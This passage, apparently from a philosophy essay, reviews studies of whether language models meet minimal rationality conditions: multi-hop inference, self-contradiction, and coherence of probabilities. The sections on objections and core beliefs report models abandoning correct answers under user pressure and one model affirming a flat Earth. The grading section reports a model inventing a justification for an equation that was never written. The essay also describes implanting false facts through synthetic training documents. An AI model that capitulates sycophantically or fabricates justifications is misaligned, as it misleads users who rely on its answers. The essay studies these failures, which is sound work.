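Claude Opus 4.5 can combine a few statements in its context without writing out any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave it tables of facts, such as a list of who won the Nobel Prize in Physics each year. Each question required it to find an entry in one table and use it to look up an entry in the next. When he repeated the tables and the question in the context, the model correctly answered every question that needed two or three lookups and more than 75% of those that needed four. He points out that the task only requires matching strings of text.

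In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested earlier models on syllogisms such as "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal. Therefore, Socrates is mortal." The models could do these, but tended to guess at random when the context also contained irrelevant premises. They then trained a very small model on a similar task. It also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so even a simple network can learn to ignore irrelevant premises.

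People also miss short deductions, as most did in the puzzle about Jack, Kate and George. A model that missed a few inferences of this length would do no worse than they did.

### Longer chains

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen models small enough to run on a home computer. They gave each model a starting fact and up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", with meaningless labels for A and B, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. At 128 steps, the seven models with little room to write out their reasoning answered every question correctly, and the nine reasoning models scored between 70% and 100%. When the researchers hid a four-step chain among as many as 128 irrelevant rules, all but one of the models still scored at least 80%.

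These scores don't establish that the models followed the chains, because "True" was the right answer every time. In another part of the study, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, but the seven models still usually answered "True". A model that always said "True" would have done about as well.

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by making "no" the right answer half the time. They generated programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A rule might be that *p* holds between two objects if *q* holds between them in the opposite order and *s* is true of the first. A model had to work back from a statement through the rules to the stated facts and decide whether the statement followed from the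 program. To make a statement unprovable, the researchers altered one of the facts it depended on.

The test covered eight reasoning models, all of which could write out their reasoning. Every model did almost perfectly on shallow proofs, but most were close to chance once proofs were more than ten levels deep. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at a depth of 20. Most models increasingly labeled statements unprovable. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly labeled 97 of the 100 provable statements as lacking support.

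A proof 22 levels deep takes far more than 22 steps, because a rule often has two or more conditions and each needs its own proof. The typical program at that depth was 62,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the proof used all of it. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, barely enough to copy out the program once, so they may not have been able to write a complete proof.

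Program length is a much weaker excuse at a depth of 10, where the typical program was only about 2,500 tokens long. Four of the models averaged 70% there, although two of them sometimes reached their token limit before answering. A careful person with pencil and paper could probably do better, but that is only a guess.

The length of the context also caused errors. When the program was very short, the same four models scored 99% on questions they could answer by finding a single stated fact. Their score fell to 86% when the program was 2,600 tokens long. This supports the earlier point that a statement in a long context is not necessarily activated.

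A model that misses a useful conclusion at a depth of 10 fails the ideal inference condition. It probably falls short of pragmatic rationality too, since the inference seems feasible. But the same four models averaged 98% at a depth of 4, so they draw many of the conclusions the minimal condition requires.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers argued about a similar failure on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move and found that their performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

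One objection was that the models had run out of context. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake usually came long before the context ran out. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves to solve, and models typically went wrong around the 40th.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of listing the moves. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, did this very accurately for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. They may have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a common programming exercise. Still, knowing how to find the moves is a different skill from listing thousands of them without error.

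A model could also make these early mistakes while getting nearly every move right. Suppose it has a 97.5% chance of making each move correctly, regardless of its earlier moves. On average, it will make its first mistake at move 40, and it will finish the eight-disk puzzle about once in 640 attempts. Its score would then be near zero despite many correct inferences. As with the long Prolog proofs, this is a failure to meet the ideal condition, and it doesn't count against meeting the minimal one.

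Some of the original test items were also unfair. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some puzzles had no solution, so not even an ideally rational agent could have solved them. But it also describes a real weakness in the models, which wrote less when the puzzles became too hard for them. In the Prolog tests, too, most models' output stopped growing as the proofs got deeper. Cherniak requires an agent to choose useful inferences as well as carry them out, and these models seem to have been bad at choosing when to keep going.

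### Reversing a fact learned in training

Models have more trouble with facts they learned in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", with 30 paraphrases of each. The names always came before the descriptions for some of the facts and after them for others. They then asked about each fact in both directions:

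| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

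People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as this one. They suggest that training on "A is B" teaches a model to produce B after A but does not make it store anything about A with B.

GPT-4 has no trouble inferring that B is A when "A is B" is in its context, so the reversal curse is not a general inability to make that inference. The failure also depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the curse by also training models on text with the word order reversed.

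Nobody will ever ask most of these reversed questions, and a model that could not answer them would fall short only of deductive closure. But when a user does ask who directed *A Journey Through Time*, the answer is useful, so a model that can't give it also fails the ideal inference condition. In Cherniak's terms, this looks like a failed memory search. The model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it from the description, much as someone may recognise a word they could not recall.

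### Combining two facts learned in training

A model can also know two facts and fail to put them together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", an invented city. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two steps, called hops, one for each fact. The researchers included the two-hop questions in the training for 450 pairs and tested the models on the questions for the other 243.

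The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama 3 8B did better than chance if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in its context. It also answered about 20% of the questions correctly when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact it had already learned.

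This is much like Jones's failure to combine two results that he had proved separately.

More capable models can combine some real facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) He tried to choose combinations that a model could not have memorised, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

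| Model, answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's reasoning. He counted an answer as wrong if it came with any visible reasoning, but the model could have done some reasoning that he couldn't see.

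Newly trained facts are still harder to use than old ones. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three models false facts, such as that a person is a citizen of Japan. The models repeated these facts correctly at least 97% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. For facts they had learned earlier, they correctly answered just over half of such questions. Many of their mistakes repeated the new fact, such as giving "Japan" as the name of a head of state.

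To find out which step had failed, Shi then replaced part of a model's internal state as it processed the phrase "that person's country", using the state from when it reads the word "Japan". This largely restored the second step. The model could reason about Japan, but training had taught it to output the word without linking the person to what it knew about the country. When Shi changed the training to create that link, the three models answered 62–71% of the questions.

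It is unclear how general such a repair can be. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The training text also combined facts about some of these people, and the models correctly answered up to 78% of new two-hop questions about them. For everyone else, the models correctly answered only 1–2%, even though they could recall up to 99% of the individual facts. The models seem to have learned something about particular people and not a general way of combining facts. But this may not be a fixed limit, because *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small addition to the training data is enough for models to solve artificial two-hop tasks.

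A model that immediately gives a wrong answer to a useful two-hop question fails the ideal inference condition. The error would threaten the minimal condition only if the model could never combine its stored facts, and models usually can when they write out the intermediate step. On Cherniak's account, a person's stored beliefs can't interact until the person recalls them. Someone asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death would first think "Tesla died at 86" and then get to radon. Requiring an immediate answer prevents the model from writing down that first step.

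### How far implanted facts spread

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for consequences that nobody had directly asked the model to draw. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). Their most successful method was to train Llama on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that another model had written as if the falsehood were true.

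They then gave the model tasks to which the false fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. After the document training, responses usually fitted the false fact, except when it was wildly implausible. Editing the model's weights directly, one short statement at a time, mostly failed to spread the fact to other tasks.

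These tests come closer than the others to what Cherniak requires. Nobody mentioned cake temperatures to the model writing the oven code, so it had to supply the relevant fact itself. Some of the inferences also led to conclusions far from the original claim. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

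The main weakness of the evidence is that the descriptions behind the training documents included some of each fact's implications, so the model may have remembered reading about hot ovens and bakery safety. This could also help explain why Llama did so much better than the models in Shi's experiment, which mostly saw paraphrases of a single sentence. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a fact much better than paraphrases did. The documents probably did not cover every estimate the model later made, but a stricter test would remove the tested implications from them.

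Slocum and colleagues also got the model to use false facts by stating them persuasively in its context, but it often gave them up when another model argued against them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes models rely more on facts in the context, although they still give way when challenged repeatedly. A model can evidently reason from a premise without being committed to it, as a novelist reasons from her detective's point of view. Tests with invented premises may therefore show that a model can draw useful conclusions without showing that it believes the premises.

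Even with these doubts, the oven code and the bakery estimates are good evidence that Llama meets the minimal inference condition. On several kinds of task, it used a stored fact when the fact was relevant to what a user wanted.

### Hard problems solved and easy ones missed

Models often fail at different tasks from the ones people find hard. GPT-5.4 Pro found the idea behind the proof of Erdős's conjecture, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Very few people could have found either proof. Yet GPT-5.5, from the same family, gave the wrong answer to a third of the Prolog questions at a depth of 20. A patient student could learn to follow Prolog rules in an afternoon, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter answers even the largest of these questions in half a second.

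Differences between the two tasks help explain this contrast. The Erdős problem needed a new approach, and experts could then repair the model's poor write-up. A deep Prolog proof needs no new ideas, but it has many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. We also mostly hear about the problems that models solve, whereas benchmark scores include every failure.

The proofs are strong evidence that models can choose and make useful inferences. Nobody told GPT-5.4 Pro to break numbers down by dividing out factors at random. Cherniak holds that no particular inference is compulsory, so missing an easy one elsewhere doesn't undermine this evidence. But an observer who knows only about the proofs will badly mispredict how models answer the Prolog questions.

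### Is written reasoning the model's own?

Models do much better on many of these tests when they can write out their reasoning, so it matters whether we credit them with the inferences they make this way. A model that writes out its reasoning still makes the inferences itself, as does a person who works out a sum on paper. An experimenter who added "Russ's spouse is Hay" to the context would be doing half of the work for the model, but a model that writes this sentence itself has had no help. The sentence comes from the model's weights and becomes part of the conversation, and the conversation is the best candidate for the system that holds the beliefs.

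However, the written steps may not be how the model reached its answer. Greenblatt found that appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to two-hop questions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%, although the numbers had nothing to do with the questions. Extra text seems to help partly by giving the model more computation before it answers. More text is not always better, though. On a set of hard Chinese logic problems in *HyperLogic* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were the most accurate of seven models, and both typically wrote less than half as much as GLM-5.3.

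A model can also give wrong reasons for a right answer. At a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 Prolog statements unprovable, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, the summaries incorrectly listed as missing a different fact that the model could have proved. Models often answered "unprovable" at that depth, so some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses rather than inferences.

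To meet the minimal inference condition, a model has to reach useful conclusions from its beliefs often enough that chance is a poor explanation. It may write out as many steps as it needs, and it does not have to describe its reasoning accurately, which people often can't do either.

Whether a model reasons in writing affects what we should expect it to do. Suppose a guest has told the model that she can't eat whatever her sister is allergic to, and the model learned about the sister's peanut allergy in training. If it writes "her sister is allergic to peanuts" before planning the meal, it will probably leave out dishes with peanuts. If it has to name a dish immediately, we should be much less confident that it will avoid them.

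## Do language models contradict themselves, and do they repair it?

A model may leave satay off a menu because a guest is allergic to peanuts, then say that satay is safe for her when the user words the question differently. An agent can hold some contradictions like this and still meet Cherniak's minimal consistency condition, as long as it would remove others. So we need to know whether a model removes its contradictions, as well as how often it produces them.

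### Which conflicting answers count

A language model can give conflicting answers when a user repeats or rewords a question, and it can contradict what it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

Repeating a prompt word for word mostly measures random variation in a model's answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran 200 tests five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of the runs agreed with the majority result for that test. About one run in thirteen therefore differed by chance, so a single change of answer after a rewording does not show that the rewording caused the change.

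Random variation is also a poor reason to ascribe contradictory beliefs. If a model answers "yes" on 60% of runs and "no" on the rest, it is simpler to say that it is unsure than that it believes both. But if it always answers "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another, chance cannot explain the difference, and there is some reason to treat each answer as a belief. The table shows where Cherniak's condition applies if we treat only steady answers as beliefs.

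| Where the conflicting answers come from | Weights | Conversation | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt on different runs | No | No | No |
| Different wordings in separate conversations | Yes | No | Yes, if the same character gives both |
| A single conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the same character gives both |

Most experimenters ask each version of a question in a new conversation. Their results show how well a model's answers in one conversation predict its answers in another, but not whether the model repairs contradictions within a conversation.

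### Questions with "not" in them

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked them again with a negation added. Any other city would be a good answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but the eight models tested repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. When models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city.

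Yoon and colleagues looked inside four smaller models and found one reason they repeat "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Negation weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened those that favour some other city, but when the weakening was not strong enough, the model still answered "Madrid". Some of the repetition may also occur because people rarely ask such questions, so a model might treat the "not" as a slip and answer the question the user seems to have meant.

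This explains why the open models repeated an answer *more* often when they were more confident in it. A well-supported answer is harder for these models to suppress, whereas a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find Madrid especially easy to rule out.

Such a model may have one belief about Madrid and handle "not" badly, so we shouldn't conclude that it believes both that Madrid is the capital and that it is not. We could check by asking it to plan a visit to the Spanish capital. If it always sends the user to Madrid, the belief guides what it does, and its answer to the negated question is an isolated failure.

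The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for negation by prefix ("impossible") and negation by the word "not" ("not possible"). It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one.

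Models can give conflicting answers even when the questions contain no negation. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) told three small models about situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. They asked how likely the token was to be red and, separately, how likely it was to be blue. The conflict between the two answers was two to ten times as large as the difference made by a simple paraphrase, and it persisted under repeated sampling.

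### Irrelevant sentences and changed options

Experimenters can also keep the question the same and change the text around it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, they added "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" to an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with irrelevant sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the answers shifted.

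Answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to arithmetic problems, the correct answer was more stable about 92% of the time. Agreement across paraphrases was a slightly worse guide, at 84%. On a set of statistics questions, though, the correct answer was more stable under added sentences only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At least on some subjects, then, models' answers shift most where the models don't know the answer and may have no belief to contradict.

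Multiple-choice questions add another source of conflict, because a model may choose an option because of its position or label. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the order of the options so that a bias towards one position would not look like a preference for one answer.

Mancoridis and Hitzig had each of ten models rewrite the options in a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then asked the same model to solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, but there were too few trials to distinguish this from chance. Some of these failures may not be contradictions, because a model that accidentally left a correct option in the question would be right to choose it.

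### Why a fairly stable model still contradicts itself

Suppose each of a model's answers has a 0.95 chance of staying the same when the question is reworded, independently of the others. The chance that all the answers stay the same is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, for ten answers and 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, for a hundred. Such a model is almost certainly not ideally consistent, but an observer who predicts that any particular answer will stay the same will be right 19 times out of 20.

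GPT-5.4 did slightly better than this in Gu and Chen's tests. If the rewordings failed independently, its scores would mean that each had about a 97% chance of passing.

GPT-5.4's failures were concentrated in questions with stacked negations. It made an error in about 47 of the 350 sets of rewordings, and 25 of these were among the 50 sets built on stacked negations.

This makes the model easier to predict. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers each have a 0.99 chance of surviving and the other ten each have a 0.59 chance. The average is still 0.95. But if an observer knows which ten are fragile and avoids them, any ten of the remaining answers will all survive about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% if every answer had a 0.95 chance.

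### Rejecting their own answers

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fails to write lines that follow the scheme, but correctly identifies its own lines as not rhyming. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human misunderstanding of the concept would produce this combination of answers.

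One study measured how often models contradict themselves by asking them to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them in a separate conversation whether what they had written was an example. It scaled the results so that 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it agreed no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it rejected its own classification 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

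GPT-4o's failed rhyme is weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs than it seems, because a model may know what an ABAB scheme is and still be unable to follow it while writing. Similarly, someone who winces at their own out-of-tune singing knows the melody but can't produce it. The evidence for a contradiction is stronger when the task is easy and the model still contradicts itself about whether it succeeded.

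Newer models still contradict themselves on some tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig gave twelve tests of this kind to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On their scale, 0 now means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when asked to produce a valid example of a concept and then recognise it. But they did no better than chance when asked to give a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge that explanation.

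Consistency is also different from correctness. In the same study, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had identified. This pattern held across models, but a single model's consistency on a topic did not predict its mistakes on that topic. A model can be consistent by making the same mistake every time, so a high consistency score is weak evidence of whether it would detect the mistake.

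### Noticing that something is wrong

A model has to detect a contradiction before it can repair it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill by giving nine reasoning models maths solutions with a valid final answer but bad reasoning, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. But GPT-5 detected the bad reasoning only 51.6% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 83.4%.

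The models often worked out the answer themselves and approved the solution because its answer matched theirs. Some models instead invented a justification. When GPT-6 Astra graded a circular solution about cars and trucks, it gave full marks for an equation the student had never written.

The models had not written the solutions, and most of the flaws were gaps rather than contradictions. Still, the results suggest that a model is likely to overlook a contradiction in its own reasoning if the conclusion looks right.

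### Changing an answer when the user objects

Models often change their answers when someone challenges them. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up correct answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time when a user objected, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Part of this gap is expected, since a model that gives up a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one, but objections still did more harm than good for these models.

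A model that correctly says Brendan Canty is a musician, then calls him a poet when the user objects, has replaced one claim with another, which is different from tolerating a contradiction. Lowering one's confidence when someone disagrees may also be reasonable. The problem is that we can no longer use the model's first answer to predict its second.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of yielding from responding to evidence. They either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a note with relevant information. When challenged, four small models gave up an average of 17.1% (Qwen3) to 73.6% (Llama 3.2) of their correct answers. When given the note, they corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers. All four used the same information less often when the user presented it as a personal opinion, so they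 were not simply agreeing with whatever the user said.

Huang and Zhang studied eleven larger models, with a better control for chance. They showed each model a short moral story, its own verdict and an objection from a user, then asked for the verdict again. As the control, they repeated the request without the objection. The table shows how much the objection raised the rate of changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models.

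| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its position under either kind of objection. For the other models, the response to one kind barely predicted the response to the other, so calling a model "stubborn" or "compliant" is misleading without saying which kind of objection the user made.

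Models yielded most where they were already unsure. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on a story 21 times beforehand. On ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts had been fairly mixed, the opposite opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 91.7 points. On stories where all 21 verdicts had agreed, the increase was 17.5 points.

Because people disagree about moral questions, Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, where it is clear whether a changed answer is an improvement. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two, although only the first model checked which answer was right.

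### Giving up the right belief

An agent that is shown a conflict between two of its claims has to decide which to give up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) set up conflicts of this kind within a single conversation. They chose five claims that a model should be very reluctant to abandon, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that people landed on the Moon.

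Without giving any evidence against these claims, they got a model to concede something else and then used that concession against it. For example, a model might agree that it and the user were partners who needed shared beliefs, and the user would then say that he did not believe in evolution. A sensible agent would keep its belief in evolution and take back what it had said about partnership.

The eight models tested in October 2025 often did the opposite. DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". The eight successors tested in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade. They often made the kind of repair that Cherniak's condition requires by identifying the inconsistency, explaining what was wrong with the user's premise and keeping the original claim, even when the user threatened to end the conversation.

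Every model eventually gave way on some path. The newer ones were most vulnerable to arguments about their own nature. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then concluded that they could not be sure of the claim. A person might admit that she cannot answer a sceptic and still believe that the Earth is round, but no model did this when it gave way.

Sokol and colleagues used a strict test. They challenged each model twenty times in a row, repeated this five times, and counted the model as giving way if it suspended judgment even once. Cherniak requires an agent to remove only some inconsistencies, so a model that failed once in a hundred exchanges would not fall below his minimum.

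It is also unclear whether these models changed their beliefs. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o explained that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. It may have been drawing consequences from a new belief, or playing a part like the Loch Ness guide. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers in which a model was openly pretending, but they acknowledge that a model might pretend without saying so.

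A more direct experiment would show a model two contradictory answers it had given without pressure, then ask it to continue a task that depended on one of them. In the dinner example, we could show the assistant that it had called satay both safe and unsafe, then look at the next menu. This would test whether the repair affected what the model did as well as what it said.

### Repairs that last

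A repair normally lasts only for the conversation in which it is made, but training can make a model more consistent in later ones. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained T5 models, which are tiny by current standards, on artificial text. The models were inconsistent overall at first. Further training on text the models had generated themselves gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent. It also made the models better at adjusting other beliefs when they received new evidence.

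Recent methods target particular kinds of inconsistency. Yoon and colleagues trained models so that the more confident they were in an answer, the further they moved away from it when the question was negated. This reduced negation errors and harmed the models' other abilities less than standard training did. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to answer more consistently across paraphrases, and *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) tries to align the answers a model produces with those it approves as a judge.

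Such training can make a model look more consistent while making it worse at correcting its errors. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced how often the model gave in by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model used a note to correct itself by 53.7 points. The two behaviours involved many of the same parts of the network. Training the model to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones at the same time helped but did not always solve the problem.

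It also matters who makes the repair. If a surgeon could remove one of two contradictory beliefs from a sleeping patient, we would not say that the patient had resolved the contradiction. A developer who retrains a model is in a similar position to the surgeon. Self-training is a harder case because the model generates the text, though someone else decides to train on it. So if the weights hold the beliefs, the model has trouble meeting Cherniak's condition, but a conversation can meet it.

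### Do the contradictions fall below the minimum?

Someone who thinks that models fall short of the threshold for agency can argue that we already cannot predict many of their answers by ascribing beliefs to them. When Sonnet 5 is unsure about a moral story, we can predict its next verdict almost exactly from the user's opinion, but we learn very little from its last verdict. The rule "it agrees with the user", which belongs to the design stance, predicts its answer better than any belief we could ascribe to it. A determined user can get a model to give up even the claim that 2 + 2 = 4, so no belief seems entirely safe from the user's influence.

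The best reply is that these failures are limited to particular kinds of cases. Sonnet 5's verdicts were that easy to overturn on only ten of the 240 stories. On most of the others, all 21 of its earlier verdicts agreed, and they still predicted well what it would say under pressure. GPT-5.4's errors were concentrated on stacked negations, and more reasoning helped it with those. Newer models also sometimes find the faulty premise in a contradiction and reject it.

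Outside the cases where a model is known to fail, we can still predict its answers by ascribing beliefs to it. Being able to predict its failures would not be enough by itself, since we can also predict a thermostat's. Cherniak requires only that we can predict the model's answers from its ascribed beliefs in this way, and that the model removes some of the inconsistencies that do arise.

The reply is therefore more convincing than the objection for the strongest recent models, when they are judged one conversation at a time. It is much less convincing for a model like Llama 3.2, which gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one. Llama 3.2 corrected 64% of its wrong answers after reading a note, but the note often contained the right answer, so the model may only have copied it.

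## Do a model's probabilities, preferences and actions fit together?

A model might never say both that satay is safe for a guest and that it is not, yet give the first claim a probability of 60% and the second 55%, when the two should add up to 100%. An ideally rational agent would have coherent probabilities and preferences, and would act on both. Cherniak requires far less coherence, and his most general condition concerns action. A model with incoherent probabilities could therefore still be an agent if its beliefs guided what it did, but a model whose probabilities never affected its choices could not be one, however coherent they were.

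### Bets that are certain to lose

Suppose a model treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets. It assigns event A a probability of 0.60, so it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A happens. It also assigns a probability of 0.55 to A not happening, so it will pay $0.55 for a ticket worth $1 if A doesn't happen. A trader sells it both tickets for a total of $1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model loses $0.15 whether or not A happens. If its two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader could instead buy both tickets from the model and be certain of a profit.

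A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can construct one against someone's probabilities if and only if those probabilities break the laws of probability. The money only illustrates the conflict in the model's valuations. It values the two tickets together at $1.15 and a dollar at $1, even though holding both tickets is the same as holding a dollar.

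Intransitive preferences cause a similar problem, which economists call a money pump. Davidson found it hard to make sense of the woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If she has tea, she will pay a cent to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She ends up with the drink she started with and three cents less.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

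Simon Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models cannot avoid these traps because of how they work. Roughly, the argument goes:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and its output reflects these probabilities.
2. So when someone asks it for a forecast or a choice, its answer depends on which answer is likely as text, given the prompt.
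3. How likely the description of an action is as text is different from how valuable the action is, and probabilities of text cannot be forced into the structure that values need. Forecasts have the same problem.
4. So the model's forecasts will be incoherent and its preferences intransitive.
5. So a trader can construct Dutch books and money pumps against it.

Goldstein thinks this limits how much of an agent a language model can become. He also sees an advantage, because people might be able to control a system they can exploit.

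A model's output reflects next-word probabilities, even when the model reasons before answering. This leaves much open about how the model chooses, because the most likely text may describe the best action if developers have rewarded the model for good decisions. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the best move in a chess position is both predicting words and playing good chess.

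The argument depends most on the claim that probabilities of text cannot have the right structure. The probabilities of all the words that could follow *one* prompt add up to 1, but nothing in the model's design makes the probabilities from two different prompts, one about A and one about not-A, add up to 1. This shows that coherence is not automatic, but not that it is impossible. Developers could train a model to answer "0.60" to the first question and "0.40" to the second almost every time, and in principle do the same for any finite list of questions.

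Incoherence is inevitable only if we consider every possible question, including whether some enormously long formula is a logical truth. Coherence requires assigning a probability of 1 to every logical truth, and no finite system can recognise them all. In that case Goldstein's conclusion is correct, but it follows from Cherniak's finitary predicament, which applies to people as well as to next-word predictors.

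Random sampling can also make a model's choices inconsistent. A model that picks the better of two options 95% of the time will sometimes pick the worse one, and a trader can wait for that to happen. But the user can reduce this randomness or turn it off.

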